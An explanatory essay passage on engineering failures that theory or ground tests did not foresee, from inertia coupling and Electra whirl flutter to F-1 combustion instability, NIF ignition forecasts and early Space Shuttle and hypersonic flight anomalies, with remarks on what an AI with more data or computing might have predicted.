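
### Inertia coupling in fast aircraft

An aircraft rolls when it rotates about its length, pitches when its nose moves up or down, and yaws when its nose swings sideways. Engineers in the 1940s usually calculated pitch separately from roll and yaw. This left out the forces by which a rapid roll can make the aircraft pitch and yaw, an effect now called inertia coupling or roll coupling.

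In 1947, William Phillips came across an effect that calculations had left out. He worked at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, part of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor. *Journey in Aeronautical Research* (Phillips, 1998) describes how his colleagues had dropped a heavy model of the XS-1 rocket aircraft from high altitude to see whether its elevator, the control surface for pitch, would work near the speed of sound. The elevator worked, but at about three quarters of the speed of sound the model began to pitch violently up and down. Observers had seen light flashing off its wings as it rolled, so Phillips suspected a gyroscopic effect.

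He turned to Euler's equations for a rotating body, which he had learned as a student, and simplified them by assuming a steady roll and small movements of the nose. He had trouble with the signs of the terms that linked the motions, so he worked the equations out both ways and picked the right version by imagining the simplest case, a rotating rod.

The rod is also a good way to picture the result. Suppose that nearly all of an aircraft's weight lies along its fuselage and that it is rolling about its direction of flight. If the nose strays from that direction, the rotation tends to fling both ends of the fuselage outwards, while the air on the tail pushes them back. The strength of that push sets how fast the aircraft would swing in pitch and yaw if it were not rolling. Call these natural frequencies ω₁ and ω₂, and let p be the rate of roll in the same units. With no damping, the equation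 for the boundary of stability in Phillips (1948), in *Effect of Steady Rolling on Longitudinal and Directional Stability*, reduces to a simple condition. The nose swings further and further away when

(ω₁² − p²)(ω₂² − p²) < 0,

that is, when the rate of roll lies between the two natural frequencies. If they are equal, there is no gap for it to fall into.

Phillips wrote that engineers "ordinarily neglected" these forces, and thought this was probably justified for most conventional aircraft. But new designs had shorter wings and denser fuselages, and flew higher. In thin air the tail pushes back more weakly, but the aircraft can still roll about as fast at the same true airspeed. For one existing research aircraft at 0.8 times the speed of sound, he calculated that the roll rate would exceed the pitching frequency at 28,000 or 46,000 feet, depending on how the aircraft was balanced. He warned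 that a 360-degree roll might then put an aircraft in a dangerous attitude.

Phillips's paper appeared in June 1948. In October 1954, the test pilot George Welch died when his F-100 fighter broke up in the air. Engineers linked the accident to inertia coupling. Later that month another pilot, Joseph Walker, lost control of the slender X-3 research aircraft in a roll but recovered. Phillips recalled that his report did not receive much attention until then. It helped engineers decide quickly what to change, and they gave the F-100 a larger tail and longer wings.

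By the next well-known loss, engineers had included the coupling in their calculations, but the flight went outside the region they considered safe. In September 1956 Mel Apt flew the X-2 rocket aircraft to 3.196 times the speed of sound. The plan had been 2.8, but the engine burned 15 seconds longer than expected. ETHW's *At the High Speed Flight Station*, an account on an engineering history site, explains that a turn at this speed would leave the aircraft with almost no directional stability, so a small rolling disturbance could set off the coupling. Apt began to turn, lost control and was killed.

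Phillips's derivation needed no new physical constant. Euler had published the equations in the eighteenth century, and an engineer who restored each term that the standard theory omitted could have found the instability by calculation before anyone dropped the model. Yet Phillips wrote that he would not have tried without test data that needed explaining, and those data came from an experiment with another purpose.

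### Propeller whirl in the Electra

The Lockheed Electra was a four-engine turboprop airliner. Its development included 60,000 hours of wind-tunnel tests and more than 7,000 calculations, according to the World Airline Historical Society's *The Electra Enigma*. None of the calculations included the effect that destroyed two of the aircraft. One Electra lost its left wing over Texas in September 1959, and another lost its right wing over Indiana in March 1960. The two crashes killed 97 people, according to *Time*.

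*Lockheed L-188 Electra*, a review by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, attributes both accidents to wing flutter that began with a whirling propeller. Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can grow until the structure breaks. A spinning propeller is a gyroscope, so a push that tilts its axis upwards also makes it swing sideways. On a flexible mount, the two motions combine and the hub moves in a circle. The tilting changes the angle at which the air meets the blades, and the resulting forces can add energy to the whirl. Reed explained in *Propeller-Rotor Whirl Flutter*, a review for NASA, that below a critical airspeed the hub spirals back to rest. Above that speed it spirals outwards, in the opposite direction to the propeller's rotation.

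The investigation that found this grew to involve more than 250 engineers and technicians after the FAA limited the Electra's speed and ordered Lockheed to re-examine the design, according to *Lockheed Electra wing failure investigation*. *Lockheed Electra Action Program* describes how the investigators flew the aircraft through violent manoeuvres, vibrated a complete one on the ground, tested a production wing to destruction, and put a one-eighth-scale model in a NASA wind tunnel.

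Taylor and Browne had found whirl flutter by calculation in 1938. It caused no practical trouble for more than twenty years, and Reed described its return in 1960 as a "rediscovery". A thorough literature search could have found their work while Lockheed was designing the Electra.

But finding the paper might not have prevented the accidents. Reed noted that an undamaged Electra had an adequate margin against whirl flutter. The wind-tunnel tests produced flutter only after the engineers had made the engine housing much less stiff, as a structural failure might. An engineer who applied the 1938 theory to the aircraft as designed would therefore have found it safe. To foresee the accidents, the engineer would also have had to consider what happened when part of an engine mount broke. American rules later required manufacturers to include whirl flutter in their analysis and to show that no single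 failure in an engine mount would cause it. Lockheed spent $25 million modifying the Electra.

Reasoning by analogy from rolling aircraft to propeller mounts would have been unreliable. Phillips had recommended roughly equal stability in pitch and yaw for an aircraft that rolls quickly. A propeller mount also holds a spinning body against pitch and yaw, but Reed's review showed that whirl flutter is more likely when the mount is equally stiff in both directions than when it is appreciably weaker in one.

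Even after 1960, the theory left something out. Reed and a colleague tested a propeller with hinged blades in a wind tunnel. With the hinges in one position, the model fluttered in the backward direction, as the theory predicted. With the hinges nearer the centre, it whirled forwards at a much lower speed, an instability the theory did not predict. Other researchers had reproduced a forward whirl in calculations by adding a delay between the propeller's motion and the forces on its blades. Reed tried even longer delays for his own model, but the calculation still showed no forward whirl.

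### What a thorough reader could have found

An engineer with a good library could have found whirl flutter in the literature from 1938 onwards and inertia coupling from 1948. The same search for xenon-135 would have been misleading, because the largest cross-section then known was 50,000 barns, well below the level at which Wheeler thought there would be trouble. No theory of the time could supply xenon-135's true value, so somebody had to measure it or run a reactor at high enough power to notice the effect.

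However, even the published effects were easier to find in hindsight. A designer in the mid-1950s who read everything would have collected a long list of things that might go wrong, most of which never did. Hanford had false alarms too. Opponents of an early plan to cool the reactor with helium feared the gas would pick up graphite dust, which would scour off more dust until the graphite wore away. Wheeler and two colleagues blew air through graphite and found the erosion negligible. Graves worried that river water would corrode the fuel tubes, so DuPont tested real tubes in a pilot plant. The engineers found no corrosion problem, but the fuel unexpectedly began to rattle in the tubes.

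In both cases a cheap component test showed what further reading could not. People disagree about whether an AI that had read everything would rank such worries better than these engineers did, but it would still need some way to tell a worry that mattered, such as xenon, from one that didn't, such as graphite dust.

A margin reduces the need to rank the omitted effects, but it has drawbacks. The extra tubes at Hanford caused about a week's delay, and extra structure in an aircraft adds weight on every flight, so a designer cannot include a large margin against every effect. Phillips did recommend one for stability in pitch and yaw. He doubted that designers could keep the two equal, because an aircraft's balance shifts, so he advised them to make both fairly large. The Electra also had a margin against whirl flutter, but its designers had never calculated it, so they did not know that damage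 to an engine mount could eliminate it.

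## Known equations that could not be solved accurately enough

Phillips could write the condition for a rolling aircraft's stability in one line because he treated the aircraft as a rigid body with two natural frequencies. Physicists also know the equations that govern a burning spray of fuel or a compressed ball of hydrogen, but nobody can solve them exactly for a real machine. Computers can only approximate the solution, sometimes too roughly to show whether the machine will work.

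### Turbulence and the cost of detail

The Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the nineteenth century, describe the motion of air and water by applying Newton's laws to fluids. A slow flow often moves in smooth layers, but a faster one becomes turbulent and breaks up into swirls called eddies. Large eddies break into smaller ones, down to a size at which the fluid's viscosity, or internal friction, turns their motion into heat. The small eddies influence the drag on a wing and how quickly fuel mixes with oxygen, so a calculation has to account for them.

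Suppose an engineer halves the distance between the grid points of a simulation code to capture smaller eddies. In three dimensions, the grid now has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many points. The time steps usually have to be half as long as well, or the fluid would jump past grid points within a single step, so the work grows by a factor of 16. In general, making the grid n times finer in every direction gives

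cost ∝ n⁴.

A computer a million times more powerful therefore makes the grid only about 32 times finer.

How fine the grid has to be depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = U L ÷ ν,

where U is the speed of the flow, L is the size of the object and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. By a standard estimate, the ratio of the largest eddies to the smallest grows as Re to the power ¾. Using this ratio for n gives

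cost ∝ Re³.

A small model wing might have a Reynolds number of 100,000 and an airliner's wing 10 million or more. Because of this hundredfold increase, the full calculation for the real wing takes a million times as much computing and would need more than 5,000 trillion grid points. The largest turbulence simulations have used tens of trillions, and those were for fluid in a plain box. The Navier–Stokes proofs that AI systems found in 2026 do not reduce the computing needed, because they concern whether a fluid can reach infinite speed.

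Turbulence also amplifies small differences. If an error in the starting state doubles every second, it is about 1,000 times as large after ten seconds. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only 3.3 seconds, because the error grows tenfold in about that time. This rules out long forecasts of where each eddy will be, but it affects forecasts of averages such as drag less, because they depend little on individual eddies. Small differences matter more in a device with a threshold, where they can determine whether an oscillation dies out or destroys an engine.

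Most engineers avoid the full calculation by computing only the average flow, but averaging introduces new unknowns. If a speed alternates between 1 and 3, its average is 2 and the square of that average is 4, but the average of the squares is (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5. The extra 1 comes from the fluctuations. Because the Navier–Stokes equations multiply velocities together, the averaged equations contain similar extra terms, and every exact equation for those terms adds further unknowns. Engineers replace the terms with an approximate formula, called a turbulence model, and adjust its constants until the results match experiments.

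Such a model can be very good for flows like those in the experiments, but it may fail for others. A calculation that seems to rest on the laws of physics alone may therefore depend on old measurements, and it has been tested only over the range they cover.

### Combustion instability in the F-1

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that sent astronauts to the Moon. Each engine burned a kerosene fuel with liquid oxygen and produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The propellants entered the combustion chamber through the injector, a plate about a metre across with many small holes. They then had to break into droplets, evaporate, mix and burn.

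A rocket's combustion chamber resonates at certain frequencies, as an organ pipe does. If a pressure wave makes the propellants burn faster in the places where the pressure is already high, the extra heat strengthens the wave. Let g be the rate at which the burning strengthens the wave and d the rate at which losses weaken it. While the wave is small, its amplitude after a time t is

a = a₀ e^((g − d)t),

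where a₀ is the amplitude at the start. The wave dies away if d is larger than g and grows if g is larger than d. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer calculates g as 95 per second and d as 100. The engine looks stable. But if the true value of g is 105, the wave nearly triples every fifth of a second. An error of about 10% in one quantity has reversed the answer. (The Hanford reactor's slim surplus of neutrons was a similar weakness.)

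Nobody could calculate g for the F-1 nearly that accurately. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, list the processes involved, including liquid injection, spray formation, the behaviour of single droplets, turbulent flow and chemical reactions. These all affect one another and take place over very different distances and times. Basic research on the problem was at an early stage in the 1950s. Experience with earlier engines let the designers settle the overall shape of the chamber and nozzle with confidence, so they concentrated on the injector.

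The F-1's designers based its first injectors on those of the E-1, an engine with up to 300,000 pounds of thrust. Between January 1959 and May 1960 they ran 44 tests of full-size injectors at a million pounds of thrust. In 20 of the tests, combustion spontaneously became unstable. The pressure swings were well over 100% of the average chamber pressure, and the injector's face burned every time. The designers then turned to injectors like those of the H-1, another engine under development, which had been more stable in component tests. But the F-1 kept failing, and in October 1962 its developers began an all-out effort called Project First.

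They first chose the three most promising injectors. All three became unstable on their own, at roughly 450 to 540 cycles per second, and kept oscillating until the operators cut off the propellants. One had baffles, metal dividers that stick out from the injector's face and obstruct sideways waves. Its oscillations reached 65% of the average pressure, compared with 150% for a nearly identical injector without baffles, but it started oscillating on its own more often. A third injector had the same arrangement of baffles but a different pattern of holes, and its oscillations reached 400%.

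### Small explosions and 2,000 firings

A clean run was weak evidence that an injector was safe. After n independent runs with no failure, an engine's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. Even at 1%, a rocket with five such engines would have a 5% chance of at least one failure per flight.

The engineers therefore disturbed the combustion deliberately by setting off an explosive charge of less than a gram inside the running engine. This produced a pressure jump about as large as the average chamber pressure. They then measured the damp time, the time the engine took to settle down again. They could now see from a single firing how an injector responded to a severe disturbance, and could compare designs without waiting for rare accidents.

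Enlarging the fuel holes in the baffled injector brought the first clear progress. The injector had shown no tendency to recover before the change, but afterwards it recovered in an average of 420 milliseconds, and in 200 with still larger holes. These averages had spreads of 368 and 150 milliseconds, and another injector of this kind took anywhere from 10 to 530 milliseconds. Even a designer who understood the average behaviour perfectly would have been unsure how long a particular recovery would take.

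At first the engineers did not know why the larger holes helped. They made the streams of fuel both thicker and slower, and either change could have been responsible. Tests that varied the two separately suggested that larger holes were a real benefit. One explanation, from experiments at Princeton, was that larger droplets moved more of the burning farther from the injector's face, where the gases had mixed more evenly and the burning was less sensitive to sideways waves.

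The engineers also suspected that disturbances in the passages feeding the injector were setting off the oscillations, so they fitted dams and other obstructions. Spontaneous instability became much rarer, but these parts did not make the engine recover from an explosive charge. The parts turned out to be unnecessary, and the engineers removed them all after further changes had made the injector more stable.

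Stability was also easier to achieve if performance did not matter. In 25 tests with a specially shaped ring around the edge of the injector, the oscillations died out within 20 milliseconds. But the specific impulse, a measure of how much thrust an engine gets from its propellant, fell to 239 seconds, about 8% below the requirement. A theory of how to stop the oscillations would therefore have solved only part of the designers' problem.

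Project First accounted for about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the F-1's development, almost ten a week for four years. The engineers tried 14 basic injection patterns and 15 baffle arrangements, but more than 90% of the tests went into refining one family of designs. By January 1965 they had the injector for the engine's flight-rating tests, and in September 1966 the F-1 qualified for flights with astronauts. The finished engine had a specific impulse of 265 seconds.

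The project also used theory and smaller experiments. Researchers watched propellants burn in a chamber with transparent walls, and tests on the H-1 confirmed that large fuel holes helped. Engineers used these results to decide what to try, but they needed full-scale firings to find out whether it worked. Three decades later, Oefelein and Yang still considered full-scale test data the largest and most reliable source for designing better combustion chambers.

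Simulations can now compute the larger eddies directly, model the smaller ones, and reproduce instabilities already measured in small research engines. That is easier than predicting an instability before the test, because anyone who knows the measured result can adjust the model until it agrees. An engine the size of the F-1 also requires much more computation. A grid with points a tenth of a millimetre apart, about the size of a fuel droplet, needs roughly a trillion points to fill a cubic metre, and the flames around the droplets are thinner still. Simulation can probably eliminate many bad injectors today, but expecting it to replace the explosive charges would be optimistic.

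### The National Ignition Facility's missed goal

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California focuses 192 lasers on a tiny target containing hydrogen, to make the hydrogen so hot and dense that fusion reactions begin to sustain the heating. The laboratory defines ignition as the point at which the fusion reactions release more energy than the laser light delivered. This definition does not count the much larger amount of electricity that the lasers consume.

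Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that the facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year. Its designers have therefore always depended heavily on simulation. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) found the codes of the day inadequate for three-dimensional calculations that combined all the physics. An early plan nevertheless aimed for ignition in 2010 with 1 megajoule of laser energy. The calculations predicted success with a small and highly uncertain margin, and outside advisers thought the plan carried substantial risk.

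The main attempt, the National Ignition Campaign, ended in September 2012. Later that year, Quintenz of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency responsible for the facility, reported that the laser pulse and targets had reached the quality predicted to be sufficient for ignition. The campaign had met five of its seven main milestones, but ignition was one of the two it missed.

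The fusion output was very low. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) compared the measurements with an idealised calculation in which the fuel stays perfectly symmetrical. The calculation gave 3.3 × 10¹⁵ neutrons, 4 to 8 times as many as the experiments produced. Each fusion reaction releases one neutron and about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the calculated energy was

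3.3 × 10¹⁵ × 2.8 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 9,000 joules,

or 9 kilojoules, while the measured output was only about 1 to 2.5 kilojoules. Since ignition would have required more than a megajoule, the experiments fell short of the campaign's goal by a factor of several hundred at least.

The two comparisons differ so much because fusion reactions near ignition heat the fuel, and hotter fuel reacts faster. If the compression is somewhat too weak or uneven, this feedback hardly begins and most of the expected energy is not released. Nuclear News (2013) reported that NIF had reached about a tenth of the conditions for ignition. Even the laboratory's measure of progress depended partly on the codes, because its scientists had derived it by fitting the results of hundreds of simulations.

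### Explanations for the shortfall

The NNSA concluded at the end of 2012 that the laser and its optics had worked, but that the experimental results did not match the codes' predictions. According to LLNL, the problems that spoil a shot include uneven compression and tiny defects in the target, which mix unwanted material into the fuel. A small defect can grow during compression, much as a small error in the starting state grows in a turbulent flow.

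Such defects are hard to simulate because they are tiny compared with the target and can be anywhere on it. Clark, Hinkel and colleagues compared more than two dozen experiments with two-dimensional simulations. Such simulations typically save computing time by assuming that the target is symmetrical about an axis, like a pot on a potter's wheel. They must therefore represent a single bump as a ridge running all the way round the target, which may grow differently from a bump.

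According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013), scientists also could not simulate the interaction between the laser light and the hot gas around the target for the whole facility. They could, however, do calculations of this interaction that had been unimaginable 12 years earlier. Improvements to the models had brought the simulated reflections of laser light closer to the measured ones.

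NIF is therefore a mixed case of unsolved equations and missing data. Its designers lacked the computing power to solve the equations in full detail, but they also lacked data on the exact flaws in each target, which no amount of computing could have supplied. It is hard to tell from the fusion output alone how much each problem contributed.

The experts were not sure whether further work would succeed. In May 2012, officials asked each outside reviewer for the probability of ignition by the end of that year, according to the Department of Energy's *Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012). After the campaign failed, another expert report found too many uncertainties to predict whether the approach would ever work. In 2016, the NNSA wrote that the question was whether NIF could reach ignition in its existing configuration, no longer when it would, according to the American Institute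 of Physics.

### Ignition and later records

By December 2013 NIF was producing 17 kilojoules of fusion energy from 1,900 kilojoules of laser light, according to Edwards (2013), in *NIF*. Heating by the fusion reactions themselves roughly doubled that output, so the feedback had at least begun. The next large jump came in August 2021, when one shot released 1.35 megajoules. That was 25 times the 2018 record and eight times the yields from earlier in 2021, according to Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021). The facility achieved ignition on 5 December 2022.

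| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Fusion ÷ laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 1.9 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The April 2025 result comes from LLNL's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026), which gives the previous record as 5.2 megajoules, set in February 2024. In February 2026, the facility's director still listed the 2025 yield as a highlight in *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026). By then, damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy.

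Ignition came about ten years after the campaign's deadline. It does not show that the NNSA's doubts in 2016 were unreasonable, because they concerned the facility as it was then. Before the successful shot, the laser energy rose 8%, from 1.9 to 2.05 megajoules, and the designers changed the target to use the extra energy. Together, these changes more than doubled the fusion output. When modest changes affect the output this much, even a good simulation can be far off.

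### The odds for December 2022

Before the successful shot, a team at the laboratory had estimated its chances. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* describes a method that combines simulations, machine learning and the results of past experiments. Gaffney, Humbird, Jones and colleagues explain in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* that scientists adjust the simulations until they agree with past shots, then apply the adjusted model to a new one. They have few shots, the instruments do not measure everything, and the results vary from shot to shot for unknown reasons.

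To see how such a forecast works, let θ stand for the possible faults in a shot, such as defects in the target or an uneven laser pulse. The team starts with a judgement of how likely each combination of faults is, written P(θ), and corrects it using Bayes' rule:

P(θ | past shots) ∝ P(past shots | θ) × P(θ).

The team assigns higher probabilities to combinations of faults that would have produced results like the real ones, and lower probabilities to the others. It then calculates how the new design would perform under each combination. The probability of ignition is the total probability of the combinations in which the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy. A detailed simulation can take days, but a neural network trained on many simulations can estimate the results of others much faster.

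Repeat shots were especially useful. After the success of August 2021, the laboratory fired several more shots with the same target design, so the differences between the results showed how much the targets and the laser varied in practice. The team assumed that the new design would be subject to similar variations. LLNL says the method drew on hundreds of thousands of simulations, and Gizmodo reports that the analysis took more than 30 million processor hours.

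A few days before the shot, the team told the laboratory's leaders that the chance of ignition was just over 50%. The model behind that estimate gave 17.3% for the August 2021 design. For the new shot, it projected a fusion output two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4 megajoules. The actual output was 3.15 megajoules. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reported the forecast later that month.

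*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (*Science*, 2025) gives a higher figure, stating in its abstract that the model predicted ignition before the experiment with a probability above 70%. Gizmodo puts the figure at 74%, but also reports that Kelli Humbird, one of the paper's authors, said later changes to the model's physics had raised it from 50 to 70%. Accounts from 2022 and early 2023 give about 50%, so that figure is the better record of what the team expected beforehand. The higher figure is what the model would have predicted with changes the team made after it knew the result.

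One shot cannot show which figure was more accurate, because ignition is only about one and a half times as likely under a 74% forecast as under a 50% one. A 50% forecast would also have looked reasonable if the shot had failed. The rise from 17.3% and the projected output were more informative, since both could have been badly wrong. According to LLNL, Humbird cautioned that one good prediction does not validate a model.

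This was a calibrated prediction, meaning that the team had adjusted its model to fit earlier full trials of similar devices. The Castle forecasters made a cruder adjustment when they raised Romeo's expected yield after Bravo. The 2022 forecast needed no new measurement, so an AI with the laboratory's records and computers could have made it in November 2022. In 2009, before there were any ignition shots to learn from, the same AI would have had the codes and perhaps a list of possible faults, but no results from the facility to show how much damage each fault did.

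### How far more computing would have helped

The fastest supercomputer of 2025 was more than a million times as powerful as the fastest of 1997, when the National Research Council found the fusion codes inadequate. Because computation grows as the fourth power of a three-dimensional grid's resolution, that increase allows a grid only about 32 times finer. This helps explain why Humbird could still say in 2025 that the codes had to be simplified to run at all and could not reliably predict everything that happens in a shot.

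A better approximation can sometimes achieve more than a finer grid. In another branch of fusion research, scientists use magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its atoms. They discovered in 1982 that the plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating power is high enough. For over four decades, they could not accurately predict the necessary power from theory. In *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, Lee (2026) reports that physicists at EPFL, a Swiss university, have found a way to do so.

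An AI could plausibly speed up such work, which depends more on insight than on new equipment. It might also have shortened the F-1 programme by finding a good approximation for the burning spray and reducing the number of injectors worth testing. But the EPFL physicists knew what to explain because others had already seen it in experiments, which also gave them measurements to compare with their theory.

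Even a perfect code would need accurate data about the experiment it was simulating. The record shot at NIF in April 2025 yielded 8.6 megajoules, up from 5 in an earlier shot with the same target design and nearly the same laser energy. LLNL attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. To predict the difference, someone would have had to measure the quality of the individual target and know how well the laser would perform that day.

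## Conditions that laboratory and ground tests did not reproduce

The team that forecast NIF's 2022 shot could learn from earlier shots in the same machine. Engineers who have not yet run their device must rely on tests of models and samples, which rarely match real use in every respect. A model in a wind tunnel may have the right shape and Mach number (the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound), but it is too small and the air around it is too cool. The tests are a good guide only if none of these differences affects the result, and the engineers have to judge whether that is so. They often judge well, as when the Curiosity rover landed safely on Mars in 2012 although nobody could rehearse the whole landing on Earth. But engineers with many hours of test data have also misjudged a difference that mattered.

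### The Space Shuttle's first return

The first launch of a complete Space Shuttle, on 12 April 1981, carried two astronauts. NASA had based its aerodynamic predictions for the flight, STS-1, on many hours of wind-tunnel tests. The orbiter, the winged craft carrying the crew, reentered the atmosphere two days after launch, belly first and with its nose raised about 40 degrees. The air pushed the nose up more strongly than NASA had predicted.

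Engineers express this turning effect as a pitching-moment coefficient,

C_m = M ÷ (q S c).

Here M is the turning effect, q is half the air's density times the square of the speed, S is the wing area, and c is the wing's average width from front to back. Dividing by these quantities makes a small model comparable with the real craft. Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, put the error in C_m at about 0.03. This is equivalent to moving the point where the air's overall push acts forward by

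Δx = 0.03 × c ÷ C_N,

where C_N is the coefficient of that push. With the orbiter's c of 39.6 feet and, for illustration, a C_N of 1.2, the shift is about 1 foot on a craft 107.5 feet long.

The one-foot shift mattered because the orbiter had to stay balanced. Its body flap, a hinged panel under the engines, pushed the tail up to keep the nose down. The flap had to make up only the small difference between much larger forces, so a shift of less than 1% of the orbiter's length made it deflect about 16 degrees, twice as far as the engineers had thought necessary.

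The cause was the behaviour of very hot air. At 24 times the speed of sound, the shock wave ahead of the orbiter heats the air until its molecules break apart. That takes up energy and lowers γ, the ratio of the heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. In cool air γ is 1.4. For a gas with a fixed γ, the most that a shock wave can compress it is by a factor of

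(γ + 1) ÷ (γ − 1),

which is 6 when γ is 1.4 and 11 when γ is 1.2. Brauckmann and colleagues calculated that γ fell to 1.3 just behind the orbiter's shock wave and to about 1.14 near its surface. The shock wave therefore lay closer to the belly than it had in the wind tunnels, and the pressure on the rear of the belly was lower. With less push under the tail, the nose rose.

NASA's engineers had considered the effects of hot air before the flight, but they judged the available data too uncertain to justify changing their best estimate. They widened the allowed error instead, much as the Castle Bravo scientists gave a maximum yield as well as a probable one. The flap had enough travel to keep the orbiter balanced. The predictions had been much closer at Mach 6 and Mach 10, where the air is cooler.

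Brauckmann and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a wind tunnel that used carbon tetrafluoride, a heavy gas whose γ is about 1.2 even without extreme heat. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) describes a simulation with hot-air chemistry that also reproduced it, coming within 5% of the aerodynamics measured in flight and within 10% of the 16-degree flap deflection, or 1.6 degrees. The original prediction was off by about 8 degrees.

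These researchers already knew the answer, so their success is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand. But they started from general equations for flow and chemistry, which leave less room for adjustment than a turbulence model. An AI with modern computers could probably have predicted the larger flap deflection before the flight, because engineers already suspected the cause and mainly lacked a good way to calculate the size of its effect. The AI would still have needed other people's measurements of how hot air reacts.

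### The pressure wave at launch

Another prediction for STS-1 had already failed at lift-off. *Propulsion system ignition overpressure for the Space Shuttle* explains that when a rocket motor ignites, its exhaust pushes aside the air around the launch pad and sends a pressure wave up the vehicle. NASA had predicted this wave from tests of a 6.4% scale model that used small Tomahawk motors in place of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. *Development of space shuttle ignition overpressure environment and correlation with flight data* reports that the pressures at lift-off were "much more severe than predicted".

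The wave buckled a strut that supported a propellant tank in the orbiter's nose, as Wu (2020) recounted in a talk at NASA. It also forced the body flap well past the point where its hydraulics should have suffered damage, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight*. Two days later the orbiter had to deflect the same flap twice as far as planned. The two errors were unrelated, but together they could have been far more dangerous than either alone.

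A scale model has to match the timing of events as well as the shape of the vehicle. The model was 6.4% of full size, or about one sixteenth as long as the Shuttle, so a pressure wave passed along it in about one sixteenth of the time. Its motors would therefore have to build up thrust about sixteen times as fast as the real boosters. Motors that start too slowly for the model's size produce a wave that is too weak and too spread out.

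NASA's engineers redesigned the model and used it to develop a system for suppressing the wave. By then they had measurements from a full trial to check the model against.

### X-43A

The X-43A was a small uncrewed aircraft that NASA built to test a new kind of engine at about seven times the speed of sound. A bomber carried it into the air on the front of a modified Pegasus rocket, which was supposed to accelerate it to the test speed. On the first flight, in June 2001, the rocket went out of control before the new engine could run. According to Universe Today, a control surface on the rocket's right side failed under excessive load 13.5 seconds after release, and safety officers destroyed the vehicle 35 seconds later.

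The part that failed was therefore the one with a flight record. Pegasus rockets had launched satellites since 1990, and NASA's engineers reused some of the existing models of how the rocket behaved. But a Pegasus normally started its flight at about 40,000 feet, and this one started at about 24,000 feet, where the air is nearly twice as dense and so pushes nearly twice as hard on the fins at the same speed.

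NASA's mishap board listed three main contributors: inaccurate models of the system that moved the fins, inaccurate aerodynamic models, and engineers' failure to vary the numbers in their models enough when they checked the design. According to NASA, the investigators could reproduce the failure only by including all the inaccuracies and the uncertainties in the same analysis.

Suppose a rocket loses control only when errors use up 100 units of safety margin, and three separate errors use up 40 units each. An engineer who tests the errors singly or in pairs will see at most 80 units used and conclude that the rocket is safe, but all three together use up 120 and the rocket loses control. Testing every combination quickly becomes laborious, because 20 uncertain numbers, each with a high and a low value, have about a million (2²⁰) combinations.

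An AI could do this kind of checking well, since the work needs only a simulation code and computing time, and it could have run far more variations than the X-43A's engineers did. But it would have had to decide how far to vary each number, and if the true value lay outside that range, extra runs would not have found the problem. The mishap board also had data from the failed flight to guide it.

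The X-43A's next two flights, in 2004, were successful. NASA had improved the models, but it had also raised the launch altitude to 40,000 feet, so conditions were closer to those in which Pegasus had already flown.

### The two HTV-2 flights

DARPA, the research agency of the U.S. Defense Department, built the uncrewed HTV-2 glider to study flight at about 20 times the speed of sound. Engineers can reproduce parts of such a flight on the ground, but no facility can subject a complete vehicle to that speed and heat for several minutes.

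The first HTV-2 flight, in April 2010, ended shortly before nine minutes because of unanticipated aerodynamic difficulties, according to FlightGlobal. DARPA changed the vehicle and its flight path. In August 2011, a second HTV-2 flew stably for about three minutes, then also failed.

An independent review board spent seven months studying data from the second flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that engineers had expected the vehicle's skin to wear away gradually in the heat, but larger pieces than expected peeled off and made the vehicle roll abruptly. Kaigham Gabriel, DARPA's acting director, said that the missing skin created shock waves, and that the first of these exceeded the vehicle's design limit by more than 100 times. The vehicle recovered from the first shock waves, but the disturbances grew until it could no longer recover.

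The agency announced the findings under the title *Aerodynamic design validated and new understanding of thermal material properties* (2012), which is a generous description of a flight that ended early. Still, three minutes of stable flight is good evidence that the changes made after the first flight worked. Correcting the aerodynamics left the prediction about the skin wrong, and a vehicle with several faults may need several full trials before its builders find them all.

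### Orion's heat shield

NASA's engineers also expected the heat shield of Orion, the capsule that takes astronauts around the Moon, to wear away gradually. The shield is made of Avcoat, a resin with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. As Avcoat heats up, the resin breaks down into gas, which carries heat away, and a layer of char, which slowly wears off.

NASA had an unusual amount of evidence that Orion's Avcoat heat shield would work. An earlier version of Avcoat had protected the Apollo capsules. Engineers had also put samples of Orion's materials through more than 1,000 ground tests, run many supercomputer simulations, and flown a test version of Orion in December 2014, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis Program Hits Another Delay*.

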